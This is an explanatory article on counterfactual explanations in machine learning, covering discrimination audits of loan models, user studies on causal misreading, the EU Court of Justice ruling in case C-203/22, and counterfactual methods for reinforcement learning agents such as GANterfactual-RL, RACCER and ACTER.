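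An auditor could run the same test on every application. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) suggests that discrimination could come to light when features such as gender appear frequently in counterfactuals. But an auditor who looked only at decisions would miss some of it. A member of the group who scores 60 would score 70 without the deduction and would be refused the loan either way, so a change of ethnicity alone would never appear as a counterfactual for that person. An auditor who could see the scores would find the 10-point deduction in every case. Wachter and colleagues themselves thought that large-scale statistical analysis would probably uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions.

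Indirect discrimination is harder to detect. Suppose the bank stops recording ethnicity and instead deducts 10 points for postcodes where most of the group live. A test that changes ethnicity now finds nothing, because the model no longer uses it. Altmeyer and colleagues recognise that their training method has the same weakness, since a feature that people can in theory change may reveal much of the information in a protected one. In the bank's case, a search for advice might even suggest moving house. Leben responds to a related objection, that race is too complex to change like a single entry in a form, by proposing to vary the features that best predict it. An auditor who did this would find the postcode rule if they had enough data to identify those features.

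Giving everyone equally good advice does not correct a biased model. In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) train a program to give similar people similar suggestions and different groups comparable options. When the program was trained for both aims, its suggestions changed the model's prediction for 97.9% of one group and 99.1% of the other on the Adult census data. The program does not change the model itself, so any unfair decisions it made remain unfair.

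### Buying an office plant to get a pay rise

A loan applicant benefits as soon as the bank's model gives a different output, but someone who wants a higher salary gains nothing when a program only predicts one. Counterfactuals sound alike in both cases, and Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people confuse changing a prediction with changing the real outcome.

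In the first of two experiments, 93 participants advised a friend, Tom, who wanted to earn more. They considered nine factors. Some plausibly raise pay, such as an advanced degree. Others seem irrelevant, such as owning an office plant, or are more likely to result from high pay, such as renting a penthouse. One group learned only about the factors. A second also learned that an AI system had used them to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

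Participants rated each factor from 0 to 100 on whether they would expect people with it to earn more, and on whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it "with the hope of increasing his salary". The group shown counterfactuals was significantly more willing to recommend action than either other group, but it did not rate the factors as significantly better predictors of salary than the group that saw only the prediction did. The counterfactuals therefore seem to have affected what people thought would *raise* Tom's pay, not just what they associated with high pay. They made no significant difference for the degree or for working in a particular sector, both of which people already tended to recommend.

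The second experiment, with 271 participants, produced the same pattern. Half of them read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor correlated with higher salary does not necessarily cause it. The note made people who saw counterfactuals less willing to recommend action, bringing them to about the same level as people who saw only the prediction.

Tešić and Hahn treat a recommendation as a sign of a causal belief, which is reasonable given the wording of the question. But some participants may have taken the counterfactuals as tips from a system that knew more than they did, since they were supposed to have found the system while looking for ways to help Tom. Either way, Tom would get an office plant without any change in his salary.

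Limiting advice to achievable changes could make this problem worse. A plant costs far less than a degree, so a search for the easiest change would recommend the plant first. The causal methods described earlier would not necessarily prevent this, because they calculate how changing one feature affects the others and therefore the model's output. To predict whether Tom would earn more, a program would also need information about what causes the salary itself.

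Following a counterfactual can change a model's prediction without changing the outcome it predicts. This matters most in medicine. Wachter and colleagues trained a model to predict diabetes risk among women of Pima heritage. According to one of their counterfactuals, a woman's risk score would have been 0.51 if her insulin reading had been 154.3. This accurately describes the score, but the patient wants to avoid diabetes, and she cannot learn from the model whether lowering her insulin reading would help. The same problem can arise with loans. If a bank's model favoured people who own smart watches, buying one could get an applicant a loan without making them better able to repay it.

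### What the EU Court of Justice decided

European law gives people a right to an explanation, and the Court of Justice of the European Union discussed counterfactuals in a February 2025 judgment (case C-203/22). The dispute was between an Austrian woman, CK, and the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet. A mobile phone company had refused CK a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information indicating that her credit standing was very good.

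The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court found that the regulation contains a legally binding right to explanation, contrary to what Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

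Paragraph 62 of the judgment says the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient, for profiling like that in CK's case, to tell the person to what extent different personal data "would have led to a different result". The Court thus allows counterfactual explanations without making them compulsory, and leaves the national court to decide whether one is sufficient. It does not require that the person be able to change the data.

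The Court's reasoning gives some support to including changes that nobody can make. The Court said that the main purpose of this right is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, and that the explanation must let them understand which of their data the company used. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had listed date of birth, address and sex among the data that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. If sex had affected the score, a letter that mentioned only a higher income would leave CK unaware of that effect, so it would probably not be enough on its own, although the Court did not rule on that question.

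The judgment treats checking the accuracy of one's data, which is what Aisha needed, as a separate right of access under the same article. It also limits how far companies can rely on trade secrets. A company that considers some of the information protected must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

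## Explaining an agent's choice by changing its situation

A loan application has a few named features, so a program can raise the income and see whether the bank's model changes its decision. An agent that plays a video game from the screen receives thousands of pixels, none of which means much by itself. *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2023) explains that the search proposed by Wachter and colleagues works badly on images because it tends to find noise that changes the network's output but is too faint for people to see. Researchers have therefore trained extra networks to generate a new game image in which the agent would act differently.

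### Changing the agent's internal code

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first method of this kind. One of its examples is from Space Invaders, an Atari game in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at approaching aliens. The agent moves left and shoots, but it would move right if one alien were removed from the image.

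The method needs access to the inside of the agent's network. The earlier layers turn the screen into a code of 256 numbers, $z$, and the last layer turns this code into a probability for each action, $\pi(z)$. It is easy to adjust the code until another action becomes more probable. Turning the adjusted code back into a picture is harder, and Olson and colleagues trained several networks for it:

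1. An *encoder* compresses the screen into 16 numbers. A *generator* redraws the screen from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities.
2. A *discriminator* learns to predict the action probabilities from the 16 numbers, while the encoder's training rewards it for making this impossible. The 16 numbers therefore lose whatever affects the agent's choice, and the generator has to get that information from the action probabilities.
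3. A *Wasserstein autoencoder* converts $z$ into a more compact code, $z_w$, in which small changes usually lead to other codes the agent could produce. The original code has gaps, and a point in a gap gives an unrealistic picture.

To explain a choice in state $s$, the program solves

$$z_w^*=\arg\min_{z_w}\ \lVert z_w-E_w(A(s))\rVert_2^2+\log\bigl(1-\pi(D_w(z_w),a')\bigr)$$

where $A(s)$ is the agent's code for the screen, $E_w$ and $D_w$ convert it to and from the compact version, and $a'$ is the alternative action. The first term keeps the new code near the old one, and the second falls as $a'$ becomes more probable. Suppose $a'$ starts with a probability of 0.2. Leaving the code alone gives a total of −0.22. A change with a squared distance of 0.1 that raises the probability to 0.6 gives −0.82, which is better. A change with a squared distance of 1 that raises it to 0.7 gives −0.20,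 so the extra distance is not worth it. The generator then draws a picture from the original 16 numbers and the new action probabilities.

The procedure's formula favours a higher probability for $a'$ but does not require the agent to choose it, and no step tests whether the agent chooses $a'$ when shown the finished picture.

Thirty people rated how real the pictures looked, on a scale from 1 to 6. Real screens averaged 4.97, the counterfactuals 4.00, and pictures from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93. Some counterfactuals had large errors. In Seaquest, a submarine game, one showed two submarines, which never happened in the training data. Small objects such as shots sometimes disappeared.

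### Translating a screen from one action to another

Image-translation programs can turn a horse into a zebra and leave the field behind it unchanged. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, apply the same idea to agents. They sort game screens by the action the agent takes in them and treat each group as a visual domain:

$$A_i=\{s\in S\mid \pi(s)=a_i\}$$

To find out when Pacman would go right, the program translates the current screen into one where he does. In one example, Pacman doesn't take the fastest path to a pill, but he does take it in the translated screen, where a ghost is gone. This suggests that the agent was avoiding the ghost and hadn't missed the route.

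The method uses StarGAN, an existing system for translating images between several domains. It trains a generator to reduce three penalties at once. The first applies to images that a discriminator can tell apart from real screens, and the second to images that the discriminator does not match to the requested action. The third applies to differences between a screen and the result of translating it to the new action and back, which discourages unnecessary changes. The method needs only the agent's screens and actions, not access to its network.

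Agents tend to repeat the same routes and use some actions far more than others, so Huber and colleagues removed duplicate screens from the training data and balanced the number of screens per action. They also left out actions the agent had chosen at random. Without these steps, the share of valid counterfactuals for one Pacman agent fell from 59% to 45%.

They compared the two methods on three Pacman agents, each trained with different rewards, and on the two Space Invaders agents that Olson and colleagues had trained. One of the Space Invaders agents could not see its own ship. A counterfactual is valid here if the agent chooses the requested action when given the new picture.

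| Agent | Valid: Olson's method | Valid: GANterfactual-RL | Pixel values unchanged: Olson's method | Pixel values unchanged: GANterfactual-RL |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Pacman, standard rewards | 28% | 59% | 33% | 73% |
| Pacman, rewarded for power pills | 20% | 49% | 32% | 70% |
| Pacman, rewarded for surviving | 20% | 46% | 32% | 45% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% | 89% | 97% |
| Space Invaders, cannot see its ship | 17% | 53% | 94% | 96% |

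GANterfactual-RL did better throughout and took about a hundredth of a second per picture, but the agents still did not choose the intended action for 30–54% of its pictures. One likely reason is that the discriminator only approximates the agent's choices. Another may be that the test pictures showed no movement. The agents normally receive four consecutive frames, but GANterfactual-RL generates only one, which the test repeated four times.

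The ranking did not hold in other environments. Samadi and colleagues ran both methods on two simulated driving tasks, a highway and a roundabout, and on the game Pong, with three differently trained agents for each. On the highway, 81–100% of the counterfactuals from Olson's method were valid, compared with 74–78% for GANterfactual-RL, but Olson's method changed around 90% or more of the pixels. On the roundabout, Olson's method produced no usable results. Some of the pictures also broke the rules of the environment, showing cars driving off the road or two paddles for one Pong player.

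Samadi and colleagues' own method avoids drawing pictures from scratch. They train a small "student" network to imitate the agent using only a list of object properties, such as the positions and speeds of cars. The program then looks for the smallest change to this list that alters the student's action, redraws the scene and checks that the original agent makes the same choice as the student. On the highway, 87–97% of these counterfactuals were valid, and they changed less than 2% of the pixels. The method ensures that a car looks like a car, but nothing in its search formula stops two cars from overlapping, even though Samadi and colleagues say it guarantees plausible results.

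### Realistic situations that the agent cannot reach

A counterfactual can show a valid game position and still be useless as advice. Gajcin and Dusparic give an example from chess in their survey. A player asks in what position a particular move would be best, and a program based on FACE, which looks for routes through similar records, returns a position that closely resembles the current one. But no series of legal moves leads from the current position to the suggested one, so the player cannot use the answer.

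Even a real screen from the same game may be unreachable from the current one. Olson and colleagues also tried picking the most similar screen from 25 million that the agent had encountered. Some of the chosen screens showed many more aliens than the current screen, or a game that had just restarted. The agent can reach such a screen from the start of a game but not from the current screen, because it cannot bring back aliens it has already shot.

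A driving agent can also bring about some changes in its situation on its own, while others may depend on other drivers. In one of Samadi and colleagues' counterfactuals, the car ahead is closer and the agent moves left instead of speeding up. The agent could get that close by accelerating. If the counterfactual instead moved a car in another lane, the agent might have to wait for that car's driver to move it there.

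### Searching forward from the current state

RACCER, also by Gajcin and Dusparic, only considers states that the agent can get to. Instead of drawing a new state, it searches for a sequence of actions $A$ that leads from the current state $x$ to a state $x'$ where the agent would choose the requested action $a'$. It needs a simulator of the environment, and it scores each sequence on three measures, all of which are better when lower:

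$$R=\text{len}(A)$$

$$F=1-\prod_{t}\text{softmax}\bigl(Q(x_t,\cdot)\bigr)[a_t]$$

$$S=1-P\bigl[M(x')=a'\mid x'=A(x)\bigr]$$

*Reachability*, $R$, is the number of actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *Fidelity*, $F$, measures how unlikely the agent would be to take these actions. The softmax function turns $Q$, the agent's estimate of the future reward from each action, into probabilities. Suppose an agent can open a door with a red or a blue key and prefers the blue one. It would be misleading to say that the agent would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key, because it would rarely pick up the red key. *Stochastic uncertainty*, $S$, is the probability that chance events along the way cause the sequence to end in a state where the agent, $M$, does not choose $a'$.

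The program adds up the three measures, with equal weights in the experiments. Suppose it compares two sequences and divides length by a maximum of 20 actions. The first has two actions, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and works in eight of ten simulations. Its total is 0.10 + 0.28 + 0.20 = 0.58. The second has a single action that always works but has a probability of only 0.1, for a total of 0.05 + 0.90 + 0 = 0.95. RACCER would choose the first sequence, which has the lower total despite being longer because the agent is much more likely to follow it. Fidelity also penalises length to some extent, since multiplying more probabilities gives a smaller number.

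There are too many sequences to try them all, so RACCER builds a search tree whose root is the current state:

1. Starting at the root, it follows the most promising branches to a state it has not yet explored. At each state $n$ it picks the action with the highest value of
$$\bar Q(n,a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(n)}{N(n,a)}}$$
where $\bar Q$ is the average value of the states found so far after that action, and $N$ counts earlier visits. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried, and $C$ sets how strongly.
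2. It tries every available action from the new state. Because an action can have several outcomes, it samples from the states that might follow.
3. It scores the new states, running each sequence ten times to estimate the effect of chance, and updates the averages back to the root.
4. After 300 rounds, it discards every state in which the agent would not choose $a'$ and returns the best of the rest.

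Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER in Frozen Lake, the icy grid described earlier, and in a 5 × 5 grid where an agent has to shoot a dragon. The agent needs a clear line to the dragon, but trees and walls can block it. The agent can chop these down, but they may reappear before it shoots.

| Measure | Dragon grid: GANterfactual-RL | Dragon grid: RACCER | Frozen Lake: GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake: RACCER |
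|--|--|--|--|--|
| Questions with an answer | 100% | 75% | 100% | 81% |
| Realistic answers | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid answers | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Reachability | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Stochastic uncertainty | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

RACCER's validity is perfect because it discards invalid states. It still does better if a missing answer counts as a failure, with valid answers to 75% of the questions in the dragon grid, compared with 58% for GANterfactual-RL. The last three rows are less informative about how far the methods differ, because Gajcin and Dusparic gave GANterfactual-RL's state the worst possible score of 1 if it did not appear in a search tree of limited depth. The scores near 1 therefore mean that the search almost never found a route to its states, not that the routes were long. GANterfactual-RL was also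 originally designed for images, which these tests did not use.

In many of the cases where RACCER found no answer, none existed. For example, if the dragon is in the rightmost column, a well-trained agent never needs to move left, so the question of when it would move left has no answer. With actions the agent would never take excluded, RACCER missed an answer in 8.6% of the cases in the dragon grid and about 1% in Frozen Lake.

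Developers often need to examine agents that do not work well yet, so Gajcin and Dusparic repeated the test with agents that had received a tenth of the training. RACCER's answers stayed valid and realistic, but in Frozen Lake it answered only 44% of the questions. GANterfactual-RL also got worse, with only 47% of its states in the dragon grid realistic and only 20% of those in Frozen Lake valid. Gajcin and Dusparic had expected this because a half-trained agent acts inconsistently, which makes the groups of screens for different actions hard to tell apart. In a user study with fully trained agents, people who saw RACCER's counterfactuals predicted the agents' actions slightly better than people who saw GANterfactual-RL's.

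### Changing goals, objectives and events

All these methods change the agent's surroundings. In their survey, Gajcin and Dusparic argue that this leaves out other reasons for an agent's behaviour, and list five things a counterfactual could change.

| What changes | Example |
|--|--|
| Features of the state | Had the left lane been free, the car would have moved into it |
| Goal | Had the taxi been heading for this passenger's destination instead of picking up another passenger, it would have taken the shorter route |
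| Objective | Had the car put safety before speed, it would have slowed down and avoided the collision |
| Event | Had something not blocked the shorter road, the car would have taken it |
| Expectation | Had the law allowed a U-turn here, the car would have made one |

A counterfactual can explain a single action, a plan such as a route, or a whole policy. A passenger may well ask why a car took the motorway, but is unlikely to ask why it turned its wheel by two degrees.

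These types differ in who can act on them. A taxi company can change which passenger its car picks up first, but the passenger in the back usually cannot, and nobody in the car can unblock the road. A developer can change how much weight the reward gives to safety. Choosing that weight is notoriously difficult, and Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that counterfactuals about objectives could help.

Counterfactuals that change an agent's goal or priorities are also harder to compute. An agent pursuing one goal may never visit the states it would visit under another, so records of its behaviour may not contain them. If training fixed the agent's balance between speed and safety, the developer may have to train a second agent to see what a more cautious one would do. It is also unclear how to compare the size of these changes, for example whether a new goal is a bigger change than a different lane.

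Gajcin and Dusparic add that, for an agent, explaining the past and advising on the future require different searches, whereas one calculation can serve both purposes for a loan. A search for advice starts from the current state and looks for a way to a better one, as in RACCER. A search for an explanation of a car crash has to start from an earlier state, because nothing the car does after the crash can prevent it. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains past outcomes by changing the agent's actions instead of its situation.

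### When an impossible situation is useful

A developer who wants to know whether a policy responds to an object may learn more from a state the agent can never reach. Olson and colleagues trained their flawed Space Invaders agent with its own ship hidden from view. In their counterfactual images for this agent, the ship never moved, because its position did not affect the agent's choice. When they used a real screen instead, the ship was in a different place, which obscured the flaw. RACCER would probably obscure it too, since it reaches new states through the agent's actions, many of which move the ship.

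A more direct test is to change one object and keep everything else the same. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with Amidar, a game in which the player earns points by filling in the lines of a grid. They divided an agent's possible states into three groups: those it encounters under its own policy, those it could encounter under another policy, and those that no policy can reach from the start of the game. To create unreachable states, they built a version of the game in which a tester can add or remove objects or change their properties. In one test they filled in a single line before the game began. This put the agent slightly closer to finishing, but its total reward fell to about a tenth of its previous level.

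Pong shows more clearly what such a test can reveal. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can use the paddle to judge the ball's height. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, point out that maps of the important parts of the screen highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible. The problem appears only when someone changes the game by hiding the opponent or altering its movements. The agent then plays worse, even though it can still see the ball.

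The agent cannot make its opponent invisible, so this counterfactual would be useless as advice, but it shows a developer that the agent relies on the wrong object.

An agent might also play badly simply because a state is unfamiliar, for example if it has never seen a screen without an opponent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) describes a second test that avoids this problem. The opponent stays still while the ball is flying away from it, so every screen looks normal and only the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball has changed. Conversely, an agent that ignores a change to an object in one state may still respond to that object in another, so a developer should repeat the test in different states.

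### A test on bike sharing

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, from August 2026, applies these methods, previously tested on games, to a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme. The agent moves bikes between five stations to prevent shortages. Its state has 38 features, including the weather and the number of bikes at each station. For each action, it chooses a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to and how many to move, up to ten.

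The paper presents EARL, a software library that contains three versions of RACCER and a version of GANterfactual-RL adapted to work with tables of features. The original RACCER uses the tree search. RACCER-Advance also looks forward but uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly selects and recombines the best action sequences. RACCER-Rewind uses the same algorithm to change past actions. The researchers tested all four methods on 100 states in which the agent's choice mattered a lot.

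| Measure | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER, tree search | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Training beforehand | about 50,000 s | none | none | none |
| Time per explanation | 0.0007 s | 191 s | 35 s | 71 s |
| Features changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |
| Plausible | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each method found a counterfactual for 99% of the states. GANterfactual-RL's implausible counterfactuals broke basic rules, for example by putting more bikes at a station than the station could hold. All the RACCER versions avoid this because the simulator enforces the rules.

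The choice between GANterfactual-RL and RACCER-Advance depends partly on how many explanations someone needs. RACCER-Advance could produce about 1,400 in the time it takes to train GANterfactual-RL. An operator who wants instant answers about a finished system may still accept the long training and filter out the impossible results. A developer who keeps changing the policy would have to repeat the training, because it groups states by what the agent does in them. That developer may prefer to wait half a minute for each answer from RACCER-Advance.

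The test was easier than those in the games in one respect, because any different action counted as a success. The agent could choose from about 250 combinations of stations and bike numbers, so a counterfactual might show only when it would move nine bikes instead of ten. An operator would more likely ask when the agent would send bikes to another station.

The methods also gave only one counterfactual per state, although the evolutionary versions are meant to offer a variety. The results do not include the number of actions needed to reach each counterfactual or the probability of reaching it, the two things RACCER was designed to improve. The researchers did not test the explanations on people who run such a system, and they list this as future work.

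## Explaining an agent's failure by changing its past actions

After a crash, people usually want to know what the car should have done instead. To answer, a program has to go back to a moment when the crash was still avoidable and change the agent's actions from there. Few researchers have worked on this. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts methods published up to 2024 by what they explain. It counts 176 works that explain a whole policy, 90 that explain a single action and 13 that explain a sequence of actions. Six of those 13 use counterfactual sequences, including ACTER, the method behind the example of the blocked left lane.

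### Rewinding the crash

ACTER's failure function, which gives failures a 1 and all other states a 0, can mark milder faults as well as collisions, such as driving too slowly or too close to the car ahead. When a run ends in a failure at state $x_n$, ACTER goes back $k$ steps to the state $x_{n-k}$ and looks at what the agent did from there:

$$A=(a_{n-k},\dots,a_{n-1})$$

It then searches for another list of $k$ actions, $A^*$, that starts from the same state and avoids the failure. Gajcin and Dusparic used five steps for the highway task and ten for a farming task, and suggest that a medical failure might require going back months or years. The length of this window limits what the search can find. If the crash was already unavoidable six steps before the impact, no list of five actions can prevent it.

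A fair replay also has to repeat everything the agent did not control. For the highway this means the movements of the other vehicles, and for the farm it means the weather. If $P_T$ stands for these events as they happened in the original run, a sequence is valid when

$$F\bigl(A^*(x_{n-k})\,|_{P_T}\bigr)=0$$

where $F$ is the failure function and $A^*(x_{n-k})$ is the state that the new actions lead to. As written, the test looks only at the state after the last action, so a change that merely delays the collision by one step would pass. It also assumes that the other drivers would have done the same whatever the agent did. On a real road, a driver might brake when a car moves in front.

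### Scoring a single change

Suppose $k$ is 5 and the car stayed in its lane for all five steps. If it had moved right two steps before the crash, with the other four actions unchanged, the replay would have shown no crash. The change is therefore valid, and ACTER scores it on four more properties.

*Proximity* is the share of actions that are changed, here one in five, or 0.2. For actions on a scale, such as litres of water, it is the average size of the change. *Sparsity* is the number of changed actions, here one. When actions are discrete, as on the highway, the two measures give the same information.

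*Stochastic uncertainty* is the chance of success under varied conditions, so a higher value is better here, unlike in RACCER. If the program simulates 20 traffic patterns and 17 end safely, the estimate is 0.85.

*Recency* penalizes changes made long before the failure. The paper prints the formula as

$$R(A,A^*)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf 1[a_{n-i}\neq a^*_{n-i}]\cdot\frac{2}{k(k+1)}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the two actions differ and 0 if they don't. This cannot be quite right. With $k=5$, every change would cost 0.07 whenever it happened, and changing all five actions would cost only 0.33, although the paper says the measure runs from 0 to 1. Multiplying each term by $i$, the number of steps before the failure, solves both problems. The change two steps before the crash then scores $2\times 2/30=0.13$, the oldest possible change scores 0.33, and changing everything scores 1. The program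 probably did use such a weight, because methods that changed exactly one highway action had average recency scores between 0.09 and 0.31, which the printed formula cannot produce.

Gajcin and Dusparic included recency because people prefer to imagine changing recent events. But Byrne noted that this preference does not extend to causal chains. An agent's actions form such a chain, so the preference is a weaker reason for recency than it seems. A better, practical reason is that a late change leaves more of the original run intact.

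### Why one successful replay is not enough

A valid counterfactual can have a low success estimate. For example, a sharp swerve might prevent this crash by fitting into the one gap that happened to be open, but end safely in only two of 20 simulated traffic patterns. The swerve correctly explains how the car could have escaped, but it would be a very poor rule for future drives.

Conversely, braking early might be safe in 19 of 20 patterns but not in the replay, because another car was following too closely that time. ACTER accepts only valid sequences, so it discards this option. That is right for explaining the crash, but a developer looking for a better policy might want to see the discarded option.

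The estimate is rough when it comes from few simulations. With 17 safe runs out of 20, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The estimate is also for a car that carries out a fixed list of actions whatever the traffic does. A real agent would see the faster car coming up behind and could wait.

### Searching for a set of trade-offs

Suppose four different changes would each have prevented the crash in the replay:

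| Change | Share of actions changed | Recency | Safe simulations |
|--|--|--|--|
| Brake 1 step before the crash | 0.2 | 0.07 | 11 of 20 |
| Move right 2 steps before | 0.2 | 0.13 | 17 of 20 |
| Brake 3 and 4 steps before | 0.4 | 0.47 | 19 of 20 |
| Brake 5 steps before | 0.2 | 0.33 | 16 of 20 |

Braking five steps before the crash is worse than moving right, which changes just as few actions, comes later and is safer. Each of the other three options is best in some respect. ACTER returns a set of options like these three instead of combining the measures into one score, which would require someone to decide in advance how much added safety justifies changing one more action.

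It finds the set with NSGA-II, an existing evolutionary algorithm:

1. It creates a starting population by making random changes to the agent's actual actions.
2. It produces new sequences by combining and mutating existing ones.
3. It pools the old and new sequences and sorts them into layers. The top layer contains those that no other sequence beats, the next contains those that only the top layer beats, and so on.
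4. It fills the next population from the top layer down. If a layer does not fit completely, it keeps the sequences whose scores are least like the others', which preserves variety.

Gajcin and Dusparic used a population of 50 and five generations for the highway, so the search tried roughly 300 sequences. Five actions over five steps give only 3,125 sequences, so a developer with a fast simulator could replay them all and find out whether any would have prevented the crash. Evolutionary search is more useful for longer windows and continuous actions, where trying every sequence is impossible.

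### What ACTER found

Gajcin and Dusparic trained one agent for the highway and another to grow a simulated tomato plant. At each step the farming agent either gives the plant between 1 and 10 litres of water or harvests it. The plant can die from too much or too little water, or from a late harvest. Both agents mostly did well, and the researchers collected the cases in which the agents failed.

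| Result | Highway | Farm |
|--|--|--|
| Failures | 247 crashes | 62 dead plants |
| Failures for which ACTER found a sequence | 89% | 100% |
| Sequences per failure | 2.36 | 2.04 |
| Average share of actions changed | 30% | 42% |
| Average success estimate | 0.85 | 0.0 |

ACTER did well on the highway task compared with the simpler methods, which could change only one action. Those methods found a sequence for at most 53% of the crashes, and their success estimates were between 0.61 and 0.76. ACTER found nothing in about 27 crashes, either because no change in the last five steps would have helped or because the search missed it. The results don't distinguish between these cases, though checking all 3,125 sequences would. In a user study, the sequences did not make participants better at correcting crashes.

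The farm result is harder to accept. Gajcin and Dusparic write that ACTER had the best success estimates in both tasks, but their table gives 0.0 for ACTER on the farm, the same as for every other method that found a sequence. If that figure is right, each sequence saved the plant in the original weather but almost never in any other, which would make the sequences useless as advice. That would be odd, because they also explain that the agent could often have saved the plant just by harvesting sooner, which should work in most weather. The zero may be a mistake in the calculation or in the table. Until someone reruns the test, only the highway result supports the claim that ACTER's sequences still work when conditions change.

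The two farm sequences for each failure also tended to be similar. The average difference between them was 0.09, compared with 0.37 on the highway, which makes sense if the way to avoid the failure is usually to harvest earlier.

### When nobody can rerun the past

A hospital cannot go back in time and give a patient a different drug, so *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) uses records of past cases. Its method estimates from many cases how likely each state is to follow each action, then estimates how one particular case would have gone if at most $k$ actions had been different.

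The estimated probabilities are not enough for this. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients improve under treatment A and 60 of every 100 under treatment B. One patient received A and did not improve. The chance that B would have helped this patient is not simply 60%, because the failure of A is evidence about the patient. Tsirtsis and his co-authors therefore add a causal model called Gumbel-Max, in which the next state is

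$$S_{t+1}=\arg\max_{s}\bigl\{\log P(s\mid S_t,A_t)+U_{t,s}\bigr\}$$

Each possible next state $s$ gets a score equal to its log probability plus random noise, $U_{t,s}$, and the state with the highest score occurs. To replay a case, the program draws noise values consistent with what really happened and keeps them fixed while it changes the action.

With two outcomes, this amounts to lining up 100 patients from luckiest to unluckiest. The first 30 improve under A and the first 60 improve under B. The patient did not improve under A, so they are among the last 70. Of those 70, 30 would have improved under B, so the probability that the patient would have improved under B is 30/70, or about 43%.

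To find the best changes, the program works backwards from the last step. Let $h(s,r,c)$ be the highest average reward obtainable in the last $r$ steps from state $s$ with $c$ changes left. Then

$$h(s,r,c)=\max\Bigl\{q(a_{\text{obs}},c),\ \max_{a\neq a_{\text{obs}}}q(a,c-1)\Bigr\}$$

$$q(a,c)=R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s',r-1,c)$$

where $a_{\text{obs}}$ is the action actually taken at that step, $R$ is the reward and $\tilde P$ is the probability of the next state in the replay. The first option keeps the original action, and the second uses up one change. When no changes are left, only the first is available. This procedure is certain to find the best answer under the model, and the work grows in proportion to $n^2mTk$, for $n$ states, $m$ actions and $T$ steps. Unlike ACTER's fixed list, the result is a rule that can choose different actions depending on how the replay unfolds.

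Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to 73 people who had received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression in a clinical trial. The states were five levels of severity, and the actions were 11 themes that a therapist could discuss in a weekly session. The method could suggest a theme only at severity levels where a therapist in the data had used it. With up to three themes changed, the predicted improvement was small for most patients and exceeded 3% for only a fifth of them. The researchers conclude that most therapists had chosen almost as well as they could have.

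For one patient, the average predicted improvement was 9.5%. The program tended to replace sessions on questioning negative thoughts with sessions on pleasant activities and daily structure, especially when the depression began to worsen again. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the trial considered this sensible, because patients with severe symptoms find it very hard to work on their thoughts. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited to a single psychologist's opinion of one patient's case.

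### Recovering luck from continuous measurements

Blood pressure does not come in five levels. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, extended the approach to states made up of continuous measurements, though the actions still come from a fixed list. They assume that the next state depends on the current state, the action and a luck term in a way that a program can run backwards:

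$$u_t=g^{-1}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),\qquad s'_{t+1}=g(s'_t,a'_t,u_t)$$

The first equation computes the luck $u_t$ from what happened, and the second applies it to the changed state and action. Suppose the model predicts an organ failure score of 8 after the dose a patient received, but the patient scored 10. If luck is added to the prediction, $u_t$ is 2 points. With another dose, for which the model predicts 6, the patient would have scored 8. The replay has no randomness left, so each sequence of actions has exactly one outcome.

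Finding the best sequence is harder than in the discrete case. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that it is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. They use A*, a search algorithm that always extends the most promising partial sequence, judged by the reward so far plus an upper limit on the reward still to come. To calculate that limit, they assume that two patients in similar states will stay similar if they get the same treatment and the same chance events affect them. The search finds the best sequence under the model, but in the worst case it has to try them all.

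Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested their search method on the intensive care records of 15,992 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, a doctor had chosen one of 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Changing up to three of 12 decisions gives more than three million possible sequences, but the search needed about as much computation as checking 7,400. The median predicted improvement in the total organ failure score was 5%, but for 176 patients, about 1%, it was at least 15%. They suggest that experts look at these cases more closely.

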